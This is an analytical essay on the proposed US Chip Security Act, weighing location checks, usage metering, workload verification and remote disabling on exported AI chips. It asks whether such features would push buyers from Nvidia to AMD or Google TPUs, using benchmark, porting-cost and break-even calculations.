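### Sites that cannot answer a ping

No ping can reach the chips at an air-gapped site, so its operator would fail the check even if it fully trusted Nvidia, Commerce and the software.

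Chips are often out of contact for ordinary reasons. CSIS notes that advanced chips have no network connection of their own, that many data centres have only intermittent internet access, and that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once. A rule that treated every out-of-contact chip as suspicious would therefore create a lot of work for honest owners.

CAIS Action Fund says air-gapped sites could use the amended bill's other options, on-site audits and company declarations. These solve the practical problem but may make the trust problem worse. A foreign intelligence agency that keeps its computers offline would have to either admit an auditor, who could see far more than a ping reveals, or find a company that Washington considers reliable to vouch for it.

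If Commerce lets governments and privacy-sensitive customers arrange a local audit instead of pings and they still go elsewhere, distrust is probably the reason. If they leave only where pings are compulsory, the problem was practical and Commerce could fix it. Nvidia's current requirement is weak evidence of how these buyers would react, because it covers neoclouds, which generally rent out their chips over the internet.

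### Chips sold as "tracking-free"

Rivals could also use the feature in their advertising. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) predicted that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free". American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that might seem more private to them. CSIS thinks that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could also benefit, even without better technology, because buyers may see them as politically neutral.

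Such advertising would mainly affect buyers who had not thought much about location checks until a salesperson brought them up. These buyers might include governments with few technical staff, or smaller companies that can't examine the software. The advertising could also affect neoclouds if their tenants started asking for chips without tracking.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN has already tried this message. Its article *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) warned that the Chip Security Act threatened global supply chains. It added that such mechanisms had reportedly already turned up in some American exports, probably a reference to the Reuters story about shipments. The article is evidence of how a rival might attack Nvidia, but not that the attack would work. Evidence of that would be a buyer who accepted a bid promising chips without tracking and gave that promise as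 a reason.

The usual reply is that Chinese companies have too few chips to sell. CAIS Action Fund argues that China cannot currently meet global demand, and Transformer describes Huawei as far behind in quality and scale. ITI assumes in its prediction that American chips perform better, so a buyer would have to value the absence of tracking enough to give up some performance.

AMD could make the same promise as long as only Nvidia's chips had the feature, and buyers who switched to AMD would probably give up less. The trade associations do not discuss this possibility, perhaps because they represent companies on both sides of that competition. The promise would be awkward for AMD, since the Chip Security Act could soon impose the same requirement on its exports.

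### The missing lost order

None of these organisations names a lost order or cites a survey of buyers. ITI's letter refers to "strong indications" that the bill would make American chipmakers less competitive, but gives no source for them. The nearest footnote cites only the bill.

Flynn wrote in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an ITI article published by DQIndia, that traditional allies were already telling technology companies that American vendors "need not apply" for contracts. He did not name an ally, a vendor or a contract. Since this was happening before the bill had passed, a tracking mandate cannot have been the main cause.

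Flynn's other examples are about software and cloud services. Some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain American products from government use. In his Senate testimony, he added that the European Union was considering a proposal to assess its dependence on foreign cloud services, partly because of fears of an American kill switch. These examples make it more plausible that governments would act on their distrust. They do not show how much a location check would increase that distrust, or whether a government that distrusts American cloud companies would trust AMD's chips any more than Nvidia's.

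CSIS relies on analogies to allies' second thoughts about the F-35 fighter, China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip, and the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, predicts in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many potential purchasers would be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance, and rightly so. He doesn't represent chip sellers, so his view is more independent than theirs, but he doesn't identify any of those purchasers either.

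If customers had already left over tracking, the sellers would probably know, and naming even one lost contract would have helped their case in Congress. Confidentiality may explain some of their silence, since few companies want to advertise losing a customer, but timing probably explains more. Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds only on 30 November 2026, so buyers have had very little time to refuse it.

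## The view that it depends on the feature and on who runs it

Supporters of the Chip Security Act usually describe a coarse location check, while many opponents describe a kill switch or a government window into foreign data centres. A third view is that each side may be right about the feature it has in mind. Buyers might not mind a location check, and might even prefer a chip with one if it helped them get an export licence, but they might refuse a chip with a kill switch.

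Both sides already make some of these distinctions. Nvidia defends optional monitoring, ITI accepts location checks made for commercial reasons, and CAIS Action Fund shares Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. On this view, predicting whether buyers would switch to rival chips requires knowing what the feature does and who controls it.

### From coarse location to remote disabling

| Feature | What leaves the data centre | What an outsider could infer | Power over the chip | Buyers most likely to object |
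|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location | A signed reply and its arrival time | The rough region, and how many chips are online | None | Air-gapped sites, some sovereign buyers |
| Usage metering | Signed counts of computation | When large training runs happen, and how large they are | None, unless someone attaches a limit | AI developers and the neoclouds that host them |
| Workload verification | A record of the software, or a label such as "training" | What the customer is building or selling | None directly, but it could support a penalty | AI developers, banks, sovereign buyers |
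| Remote disabling | At most, a request to renew a licence | Whether the chips are in service | It can slow or stop the chip | Almost everyone, above all sovereign buyers |

Remote disabling could technically suit an air-gapped site better than a location check, because staff could carry in a renewed licence on a drive, but a defence ministry would still strongly object to depending on that licence.

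### How a usage meter would work

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes metering as one possible way to detect breaches of export rules "without revealing sensitive data". It does not specify a design, but any reliable meter would have to solve a few practical problems.

The chip needs to count something, such as the hours it was busy or the arithmetic operations it performed. The count must survive a restart, or the owner could erase it by switching the chip off. The chip then signs the count and the date with its secret key, so that nobody can alter the figure or submit an old one. Whoever collects the counts also needs a list of every chip in the cluster. Otherwise the owner could hide a training run by leaving out the chips that ran it.

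A cheaper meter could run in the server's ordinary software, or the cloud company could file a monthly report, but both rely more on the owner's honesty. Burga wants features that resist tampering and expects some to need years of research.

A meter that counts a chip's operations can also be used to control the chip. The renewable licences that RAND proposed in 2024 could expire after a set number of operations instead of a set number of days, and the chip would stop when the count reached that number. A buyer who accepts a meter that only reports usage to a regulator therefore has reason to ask who could later add a limit.

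### What monthly totals would reveal

Suppose an AI developer rents all 4,000 chips in the Malaysian company's cluster. Each chip can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible figure for a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. In a 31-day month, the most the cluster could do is:

4,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 2,678,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The meter reports only one total a month for the whole cluster:

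| Month | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5 | 7% |
| February | 1.4 | 7% |
| March | 8.0 | 37% |
| April | 7.9 | 38% |
| May | 8.1 | 38% |
| June | 3.1 | 15% |
| July | 3.9 | 18% |

A competitor who saw these figures would guess that a large training run lasted from about the start of March to about the end of May. Large runs normally stay well below the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The three months add up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. The increase in July might mean that customers had started using the new model.

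The competitor could then estimate the model's size. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. If the developer used 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 450 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, the figures would be 200 billion and 20 trillion. A competitor couldn't tell which case was true from the total alone, but could narrow the range if they knew the developer's habits.

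The totals would not rule out that the developer had trained three smaller models in succession, or had used the chips to process a huge batch of documents with an existing model. They also contain nothing about the training data or the method. But the 38 percent figure is itself sensitive, because it indicates how well the developer's engineers keep expensive chips busy.

More detailed reports would reveal more. Chips working on the same run tend to speed up and pause together, so separate counts for each chip could show how many the run used. Daily counts would show almost exactly when the run started and might reveal a crash.

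### Why a bill is different

Customers who rent chips already accept metering, because the cloud company has to know what to charge. But a developer that reserved the whole cluster would pay for 2.98 million chip-hours in January and again in March, whether or not the chips were busy. Its bill would show only that it had a large cluster, which the cloud company already knew, and not when the training run took place.

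A billing meter sends usage data to a supplier the customer has a contract with, while a governance meter might send it to an American agency or to Nvidia, which sells chips to the customer's competitors. If a bill is wrong, the customer can ask for a refund, but a wrong governance report could lead to an investigation. A company that buys its chips outright may never have had an outside usage meter.

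The fear of leaking trade secrets is therefore reasonable even if the meter never reads any data, but it applies to some customers far more than others. A bank that runs fraud detection every day would produce a fairly flat series of totals, from which a competitor would learn little. A neocloud with hundreds of small tenants could report one combined figure that hid each tenant's usage. A developer that fills a whole cluster with one training run has the most to lose, and it is also the tenant whose departure would hurt a neocloud most.

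### Workload verification in Congress

Workload verification is meant to determine what the totals don't show, such as whether the cluster was training a model or serving customers. This is difficult because developers now train models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, so much of a training run can look like inference. A system that relied on traffic between chips might misclassify it. A signed record of the software would be firmer evidence, but an outsider would learn from it which programs the customer runs, and somebody would still have to work out what an unfamiliar program does.

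The original U.S. House bill gave buyers some grounds for concern. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have had to study possible additions to location checks, including "workload verification methods." The study could consider additions that served any foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. If the Secretary found any of these additions appropriate, Commerce would have had to require them on exported chips within two more years, without another vote in Congress.

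Flynn objected to the phrase in the March 2026 DQIndia article. He argued that "even alluding to" a duty to report customers' tasks to the American government would add to the privacy and security concerns of governments and companies in friendly markets. If he is right, a study alone could reduce sales. He did not name a customer who had reacted to the wording.

Huizenga's June 2026 text no longer mentions workload verification. The Secretary would still examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, which could include it. The kill-switch clause would not rule it out either, because reporting what a chip is doing doesn't hinder the chip. But the text drops the broad foreign policy purpose, and the Secretary "may" rather than must require additions. Rehman noticed the same change in the version the House committee approved in March. The Senate companion lists workload verification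 for study, so the wording in the final defence bill matters.

Flynn criticised the tracking mandate in his Senate testimony in June without mentioning workload verification, so ITI evidently objects to the mandate even without that more intrusive feature. If foreign customers think the same way, limiting the law to location checks would reassure them less than the intermediate view suggests.

### Remote disabling

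Burga's proposal goes further than the bill by including offline licensing and limits on the connections between chips, which would make chips in a forbidden place much less useful for training large models. Burga's draft rule would allow location checks to count towards a security certificate after 60 days and the connection limits after ten months.

For an honest buyer, the main risk is a mistaken shutdown. If a failed licence renewal stopped the Malaysian cluster, the company would lose $288,000 a day in rent at $3 per chip-hour. Its lenders would probably want to know who could cause such a failure and who would pay for it. A sovereign buyer would worry more about a deliberate shutdown during a dispute with Washington, and a compensation clause would not fully resolve that concern.

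Buyers might welcome the same shutdown function if they alone held the key. They could disable stolen chips, much as people lock a stolen phone. It would be an ordinary security product, since nobody else could limit the chips' use. A shared key would be harder to judge. If shutting down a chip required approval from both Nvidia and the buyer's own government, the US government could not do it alone, but it might doubt that anyone would ever use the power against a smuggler.

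### Who operates the system

Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, the tool that foreign neoclouds must now use. Buyers already depend on Nvidia's software, so this adds no new company. But Nvidia would be collecting evidence against its own customers, which gives it a reason to overlook suspicious cases. Customers might also worry about how Nvidia would use the information commercially.

An American agency would have no chips to sell, but many sovereign buyers fear giving Washington direct access. CSET recommends an independent operator, certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the location-technology company GeoComply and the advocacy group American Security Fund, describes a similar arrangement in which "trusted entities" would control the landmark servers. These servers would sit in friendly countries and regularly time their connections to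 one another.

Those cross-checks should reveal a server that someone has secretly moved, but they might miss one that stayed in place and reported false response times for a chip. Buyers would therefore still have to trust the server's operator, and they may differ on which operators they trust. A BIS certificate might reassure a bank that dislikes sending information to Nvidia, but it would do little to reassure a Malaysian ministry that distrusts Washington. The ministry might prefer an operator that both governments had chosen.

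### Limiting what the operator learns

Open code would ease buyers' fear that the software does more than its documentation describes. The buyer's engineers, or an auditor they hired, could read the published code, compile it themselves and check that the result matched the program on their machines. They would have to repeat this after each update, so open code helps most when the buyer can delay an update until somebody has examined it. They would still depend on any closed firmware underneath. A hyperscaler has the staff to do these checks, but a small neocloud would probably rely on someone else's audit.

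Another option is to report only a yes or no. For location, the operator could tell BIS that a chip had passed without sharing the reply times or network addresses. The operator would still see them because it needs them for the check.

For metering, a small trusted computer at the site could add up the counts and sign only the answer to a fixed question, such as whether the cluster had performed more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the previous three months. If it reported monthly, the answer in the example above would be no every month except May. A competitor who obtained these answers would still learn that the developer had run something very large by the end of May, but not when it started, how efficiently it ran or how busy the cluster became in July.

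Asking the question only once a year would also hide the timing, but it would make the answer much less useful. A cluster that served customers at July's rate for twelve months would perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the same limit without training anything. The regulator would then have to ask for more information, and the buyer would again have to explain its business to an outsider.

Local control would let the buyer keep the detailed records on its own premises, see every outgoing message and block any it objected to. Blocking a message would count as a failed check, and an inspector might follow up, but the chip would keep working. Huizenga's text would allow something similar, because any rule on reporting failed checks would have to give reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report was required. For a neocloud with an unreliable network, that grace period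 could matter more than the choice of operator.

These measures should reduce buyers' distrust, but supporters have not shown by how much. A useful test would be to offer buyers the same chip with different operators and reporting rules and see whether their orders change. Nvidia's requirement doesn't provide such a test, because it gives every foreign neocloud the same tool.

### Whether a check could attract buyers

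In June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders to argue that verification would help American chipmakers, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The companies reasoned that customers and manufacturers would be more confident that they were obeying the rules.

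The letter's signatories, which include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technologies. NBC News notes that they would probably benefit from new verification requirements. GeoComply already checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the BBC. The letter therefore serves the signatories' commercial interests as well as making a policy argument, and it does not come from companies that buy AI chips.

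The argument is still plausible, partly because opponents of the bill agree that delays matter. In his Senate testimony, Flynn warned that slow licensing, "whether actual or perceived", could make foreign customers reconsider American technology. If a location check got the Malaysian company its cluster three months earlier, the company could earn about $26 million in extra rent, before electricity and other costs. That is far more than the $1 million a year the check might cost it directly. Some Gulf buyers have already accepted security conditions in return for access to American chips.

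Burga's proposal is an example of the benefit a government could offer. Companies in certain countries, including Malaysia, could each import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had a security certificate. At the price Burga assumes, the certificate would raise the limit from $5 million to $42.5 million a year. A chip could qualify with a tamper-resistant location check alone, so buyers would not have to accept throttling. Burga based the proposal on a January 2025 export rule that the Commerce Department moved to rescind that May, so no buyer has faced this choice.

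Burga also points to a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard, which shows that a security condition can become a selling point. Governance features differ from encryption, however, because they give an outsider information about the customer instead of keeping outsiders away from the customer's data.

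The Chip Security Act promises much less than the letter. A non-binding section of the 2025 bill included "streamlined and larger shipments" as a hope. A July 2025 congressional draft mentioned possible faster licence processing for chips with enhanced security. Huizenga's 2026 text mentions incentives in general terms and would have the Secretary recommend any changes that would make export rules more flexible, but it does not guarantee anyone a faster licence.

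The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) projects that the bill would increase the number of licences that Commerce denies. Buyers with clean records could still get faster approvals, but the office does not forecast this. If Commerce licensed AMD's chips just as quickly without the check, the check would also give the Malaysian company no reason to choose Nvidia.

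## What it costs a buyer to leave Nvidia

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company dislikes Nvidia's daily check and asks AMD for a quote. Its decision depends on what it would lose by leaving Nvidia. The three views disagree first about whether that loss is large enough to keep buyers who dislike a governance feature with Nvidia.

Defection makes sense for a buyer when:

direct cost + trust cost > Nvidia's net advantage + switching cost

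Net advantage is the extra value of the work that Nvidia's system would do, minus any extra price. It can be negative.

### Training

Nvidia's position is strongest in training. MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train various models to a target accuracy. In the November 2026 round, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had the fastest time on all seven tests. It used its new Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips, for six and a large cluster of its older GB300 systems for the seventh. Chip for chip, Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300. On DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 1,024 Vera Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s.

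Those ratios compare Nvidia's chips with its previous generation, so they don't measure its lead over rivals. The nearest evidence for AMD comes from the June round. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports results on only three tests, and the largest language model in them had 70 billion parameters. Digital Applied (2026) relays AMD's claim that its MI355X chip came within 5 percent of Nvidia's B200 at fine-tuning that model, and within 6 percent at training a smaller one.

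The B200 and GB300 both belong to Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. Nvidia says Vera Rubin is 1.5 and 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 on the same two tests. If the GB300 is about as fast as the B200 or faster, Vera Rubin trains these models at least 1.5 times as fast as the MI355X. This estimate is rough because it combines two rounds with different software.

AMD has since brought out the MI455X, which it sells in a rack called Helios. Helios links 72 chips, where AMD's earlier systems linked eight (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*). This matters for training because the chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them all waiting. The first Helios racks carry this traffic over a form of Ethernet, and Shilov (2026) warns that this could limit performance in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet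 interconnects*. Nvidia's account of the November round doesn't include a comparison with Helios, so Nvidia's current training lead over AMD is uncertain.

Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round of the MLPerf Training benchmark, some on Nvidia chips and some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, in the German trade press, reports in its headline that Google is keeping pace with Nvidia. Google also trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which suggests more strongly than a benchmark could that a leading developer can do its largest training runs without Nvidia. Anthropic has trained models on Trainium, Amazon's chip, but there are few public comparisons between Trainium and Nvidia's current systems.

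These results measure speed, but buyers also care about price. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the rack. Without a price quote for a comparable Nvidia rack and a training result for Helios, nobody outside the two companies can work out whose rack trains a model more cheaply.

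### Inference

Competition is closer in inference, and Google is ahead on cost for some models. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a benchmark called AgentX that imitates the long, many-step sessions of AI coding agents. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) used it in November to compare how many tokens a customer gets per dollar from Google's Ironwood chip and from other chips.

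| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8-bit precision, but behind Nvidia's chips at 4-bit |
| Qwen3.5 | Ahead of Nvidia's GB300 at 8-bit, and at least level with the GB300 at 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 | Competitive with the GB300, and 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | Competitive, although its designers built the model with GPUs like Nvidia's in mind |

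Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number in the model. At 4-bit precision the chip does more calculations per second, but the model's answers can get worse. A buyer who insists on quality may therefore prefer Ironwood, while one who wants the lowest price prefers Nvidia.

All the Nvidia chips in the table are from the Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a provisional result in which Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as much output per watt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3. If that result holds up, Vera Rubin could well have erased Google's cost lead on this model, though Google also has newer TPUs.

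The tenfold figure depends heavily on the response speed Nvidia chose, at least 50 tokens a second for each user. To reach that speed, the GB300 system handled only 48 requests at once on 48 chips, while Vera Rubin handled 1,024 on 32 chips. At a slower speed, the GB300 could probably have shared each chip among more users, and the gap would have been smaller. In August, Nvidia had measured a gain of up to 30 times on a different set of coding tasks (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). A buyer whose customers are happy with slower answers can't count on either gain.

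AMD claims to beat Vera Rubin on at least one test. According to AMD figures relayed in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026), the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30 percent more than Nvidia's published result, and a Helios rack gives up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than competing racks. The test was offline, meaning the system had all the requests from the start and no one was waiting for an answer, so the result is more relevant to a company processing a million documents overnight than to one running a chatbot.

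AMD's MI455X could plausibly do well because it has more memory than Nvidia's Vera Rubin, with 432 gigabytes per chip compared with 288 (Peddie 2026, *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*). A large model therefore fits on fewer AMD chips and spends less time passing data between them. Peddie advises buyers to get measurements on their own workloads and actual price quotations before relying on specifications. In August, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that AMD's older chips did well on some leading models and Nvidia's on many, but they had not yet tested the MI455X.

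Companies also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that in an earlier MLPerf inference round, AMD did not submit results for DeepSeek-R1, a model on which Nvidia was promoting its records, and Google submitted no results for its Ironwood chip. Shan and colleagues expect to add Trainium to their benchmark soon.

Nvidia's chips probably still give a buyer who mainly trains large models much more value than AMD's do. A buyer who mainly serves models may get about the same value from either, or more from Google's chips, in which case only the switching cost keeps that buyer with Nvidia.

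### CUDA and the work of porting

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It includes an extended version of C++, a compiler, and libraries of routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices and passing data between chips. Nvidia released it in 2007 and has tuned the libraries to its hardware ever since. Hart notes that most AI frameworks and pre-packaged programs still support CUDA first.

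Most AI researchers never write CUDA code themselves, because they use a framework such as PyTorch that calls the CUDA routines for them. PyTorch also runs on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, so much of a model's code can move with few changes. Most of the difficulty is in moving the kernels, small programs that run on the chip itself. A developer that wanted more speed may have written hundreds of its own kernels, each tuned to a particular Nvidia chip.

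To port software to AMD chips, engineers would first list the libraries and kernels it uses. A conversion tool from AMD can replace the names of CUDA functions with their ROCm equivalents, but it can't fix all the code that assumes Nvidia hardware. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's MI300 series runs them in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong answers. The engineers would then have to compare results on the two chips, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run. Tuning the new version for speed often takes longest. The operations staff would also need new monitoring tools, spare parts, and some experience with how the new machines fail.

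According to Hart, AMD says that migration preserves about three quarters of the original code. The remaining quarter probably takes far more than a quarter of the effort, because it is the hardest code to convert. Moving can still be worthwhile. The AI company Zyphra trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,536 of AMD's MI300X chips, though that is a small model by current standards. But in tests of older chips, Nvidia's H200 responded with 37 to 75 percent less delay than the MI300X, which Hart attributes mainly to CUDA's better optimisation.

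Moving to TPUs used to require rewriting more code. Google's compiler plans how a whole program will run on the chip, and hand-written CUDA kernels do not carry over. Shan and colleagues report that Google is now working with the maintainers of PyTorch and of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that many companies use to serve models. A company that serves a popular open model through vLLM might therefore need little more than a different installation and a few weeks of testing, while a developer with its own kernels and a training run in progress might need many months.

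The Malaysian company has little model code to port because its tenants bring their own, but it risks losing tenants who won't run their code on AMD chips. At $3 per chip-hour, 4,000 fully rented chips earn about $105 million a year, so if the company had to charge 10 percent less for AMD chips, it would lose about $10.5 million a year. It might also lose Nvidia's financial support. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has made $32 billion of lease commitments directly with neoclouds, which makes it easier for them to borrow. Nvidia has begun to tighten these terms, and a neocloud that expects no support has less reason to stay with Nvidia.

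### Whether AI-written code has made porting cheaper

AI coding agents are well suited to rewriting kernels because the work is easy to check. The new kernel must be fast and give the same output as the old one. An agent can write a version, test it for both and try again many times overnight, while an engineer who knows both chips well is hard to find and expensive.

So porting is almost certainly cheaper than it was two years ago, but there is little public evidence on how much cheaper. AMD's three-quarters figure measures how much code carries over in a move, not what the move costs. Agents are less help with the later stages. Someone still has to run the new software on thousands of chips for weeks to find the faults that only appear at that scale, and this testing can't start until the buyer has the chips.

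Nvidia can use the same agents. Shan and colleagues write that when Ironwood beat the GB300 on Qwen3.5, Nvidia put engineers and "agent swarms" to work to win back the lead. Nvidia's first new entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range, but Shan and colleagues think more agents could put the GB300 slightly ahead at 4-bit precision. Coding agents therefore lower the cost of leaving Nvidia, but they don't necessarily make rivals' chips better relative to Nvidia's.

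The size of the purchase may matter more than AI does. Suppose, for illustration, that a port takes 40 engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $20 million:

| Purchase | Port at $20 million | Port at $10 million, if agents halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A buyer pays for most of the porting work once and can reuse it for every later order, so the expense matters little to a very large buyer. For a smaller buyer, delay can cost as much as the engineers. The Malaysian company would lose about $17 million in rent if its cluster stood idle for two months while tenants moved their software.

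### Who has already bought from rivals

Several of the largest buyers have already paid to make their software run on other chips. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years and presented the deal as a way to get the computing capacity it needed. Hart lists OpenAI among the first customers for AMD's Helios system. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as the deployment met targets. This in effect helped pay OpenAI's cost of switching, so the deal doesn't show that OpenAI would have chosen AMD at the ordinary price.

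Anthropic announced in the same month that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It cited price, performance, efficiency and its experience training and serving models on TPUs. Amazon had also built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as further TPU customers, but do not say why those companies chose TPUs.

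Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited tracking as a reason, and all of these purchases came before Nvidia imposed Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds, so they were not defections over tracking. But they show which companies could switch quickly, because a company that already runs its models on two or three kinds of chip can move its next order without porting much code.

Most neoclouds and sovereign buyers have no such second option in place, and Tunguz points out that neoclouds, unlike hyperscalers, design no chips of their own. They can now buy AMD's Helios racks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise is shipping, or rent Google's and Amazon's chips through those companies' clouds, as Vincent (2026) notes in *DCF Poll*. Renting works poorly for a neocloud, which would be paying a competitor, and for a government that wants to own its machines, so AMD is usually the more realistic alternative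 for both among American suppliers.

A buyer can leave Nvidia only if a rival has chips to deliver, and large customers may have reserved the rival's chips long in advance. Nvidia's supply commitments recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This increase suggests strong competition for parts and factory space but doesn't prove a shortage.

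### A break-even example

In an illustrative example, a company plans to spend $1 billion on Nvidia chips. After accounting for the price difference, Nvidia's system is worth $120 million more to the company than AMD's, and switching would cost $80 million, so leaving Nvidia would cost it $200 million. If someone cut off its chips, the company would lose the full $1 billion. The direct cost of the governance feature is close to zero.

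The trust cost is the rise in the feared chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss. The company is indifferent when:

rise in feared chance × $1 billion = $200 million

rise in feared chance = 20 percentage points

If the company thought there was a 2 percent chance of losing any American chips during their working life, it would leave Nvidia only if the feature raised its estimate for Nvidia's chips to at least 22 percent. A kill switch controlled by a foreign government might raise the estimate that much, but a location check would do so only if it caused a lot of alarm.

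Now suppose that another company, also spending $1 billion, already runs its software on both kinds of chip and finds the two offers almost equally good. Only $5 million separates them. It leaves when the feature adds half a percentage point:

$5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.5 percentage points

The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. A cut-off halfway through the chips' life might destroy only half of their value:

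| What keeps the buyer with Nvidia | Break-even if the loss is $1 billion | Break-even if the loss is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 20 points | 40 points |
| $50 million | 5 points | 10 points |
| $5 million | 0.5 points | 1 point |

A neocloud could lose more than the price of its chips, because it might also default on its loans or owe its tenants compensation. Its threshold would then be lower than the table shows.

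These chances cover the whole life of the chips, but people often think in yearly terms. The worried director in the Malaysian company put the risk with Nvidia at 5 percent a year, or about 18.5 percent over four years. If the director put AMD's risk at 1 percent a year, or 3.9 percent over four years, the difference would be 14.6 percentage points. Even this director would stay with Nvidia if the gap between the offers were 20 percent of the purchase price, but would leave if it were 10 percent.

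The direct cost of the check hardly changes the result for the first company. At $50,000 a chip, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips. With the unfavourable estimate of $125 per chip for landmark servers and $500,000 for staff, the check would cost $3 million a year, or $12 million over four years. The threshold would fall from 20 points to 18.8. For the second company, $12 million is more than the whole gap between the two offers, so it would leave even if it had no fear of a cut-off. The cost is tiny next to the price of the chips, as supporters of the Chip Security Act rightly say, but a nearly indifferent buyer compares it with the gap between the offers.

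Large buyers that use several kinds of chip may have little preference between Nvidia and its rivals for part of their spending. If they can get as much as they want of each, they will tend to divide their orders until the next Nvidia chip is worth about as much to them as the next TPU or AMD chip. A small burden on Nvidia chips could then shift some of their orders to rivals, but not the rest. These buyers might also fear a location check less than most, because many of their data centres are in the United States. Sovereign buyers and foreign neoclouds have more to fear from the check, but leaving Nvidia would usually cost them more.

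Nvidia could also offer a discount. If it earned its usual margin on the $1 billion order, its gross profit would be about $750 million, so it would willingly give up $5 million or even $50 million to keep the customer. Many buyers who threaten to leave could therefore end up staying for a lower price. A discount would work less well with a defence ministry that considers foreign control unacceptable at any price.

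### What Nvidia's profit margin implies

The examples don't show how many buyers are close to leaving. Economists have a rule that gives a rough idea. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, and has no other reason to charge more or less, will satisfy:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Elasticity here is the percentage of sales the company would lose if it raised its price by 1 percent. The reasoning is that a company whose customers leave easily can't charge much above cost, so a high margin is a sign that customers don't leave easily.

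Nvidia doesn't publish its marginal cost, but its gross margin can serve as a rough stand-in. It was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. This covers the whole company, but data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported, so it is mostly about them. The rule then gives:

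elasticity = 1 ÷ 0.748 ≈ 1.34

For the following quarter, secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent, which would raise the elasticity to about 1.4.

A feature that buyers dislike works somewhat like a price increase. An elasticity of 1.34 means that Nvidia would lose about 1.3 percent of its sales if the feature bothered every buyer as much as a 1 percent price increase. The loss would be about 0.7 percent if it bothered them as much as a 0.5 percent increase, and about 6.7 percent if it bothered them as much as a 5 percent increase. Some of the loss would come from buyers purchasing fewer chips rather than switching to rivals. The estimate fits the break-even example if most buyers have a wide gap between their options and a few have almost none.

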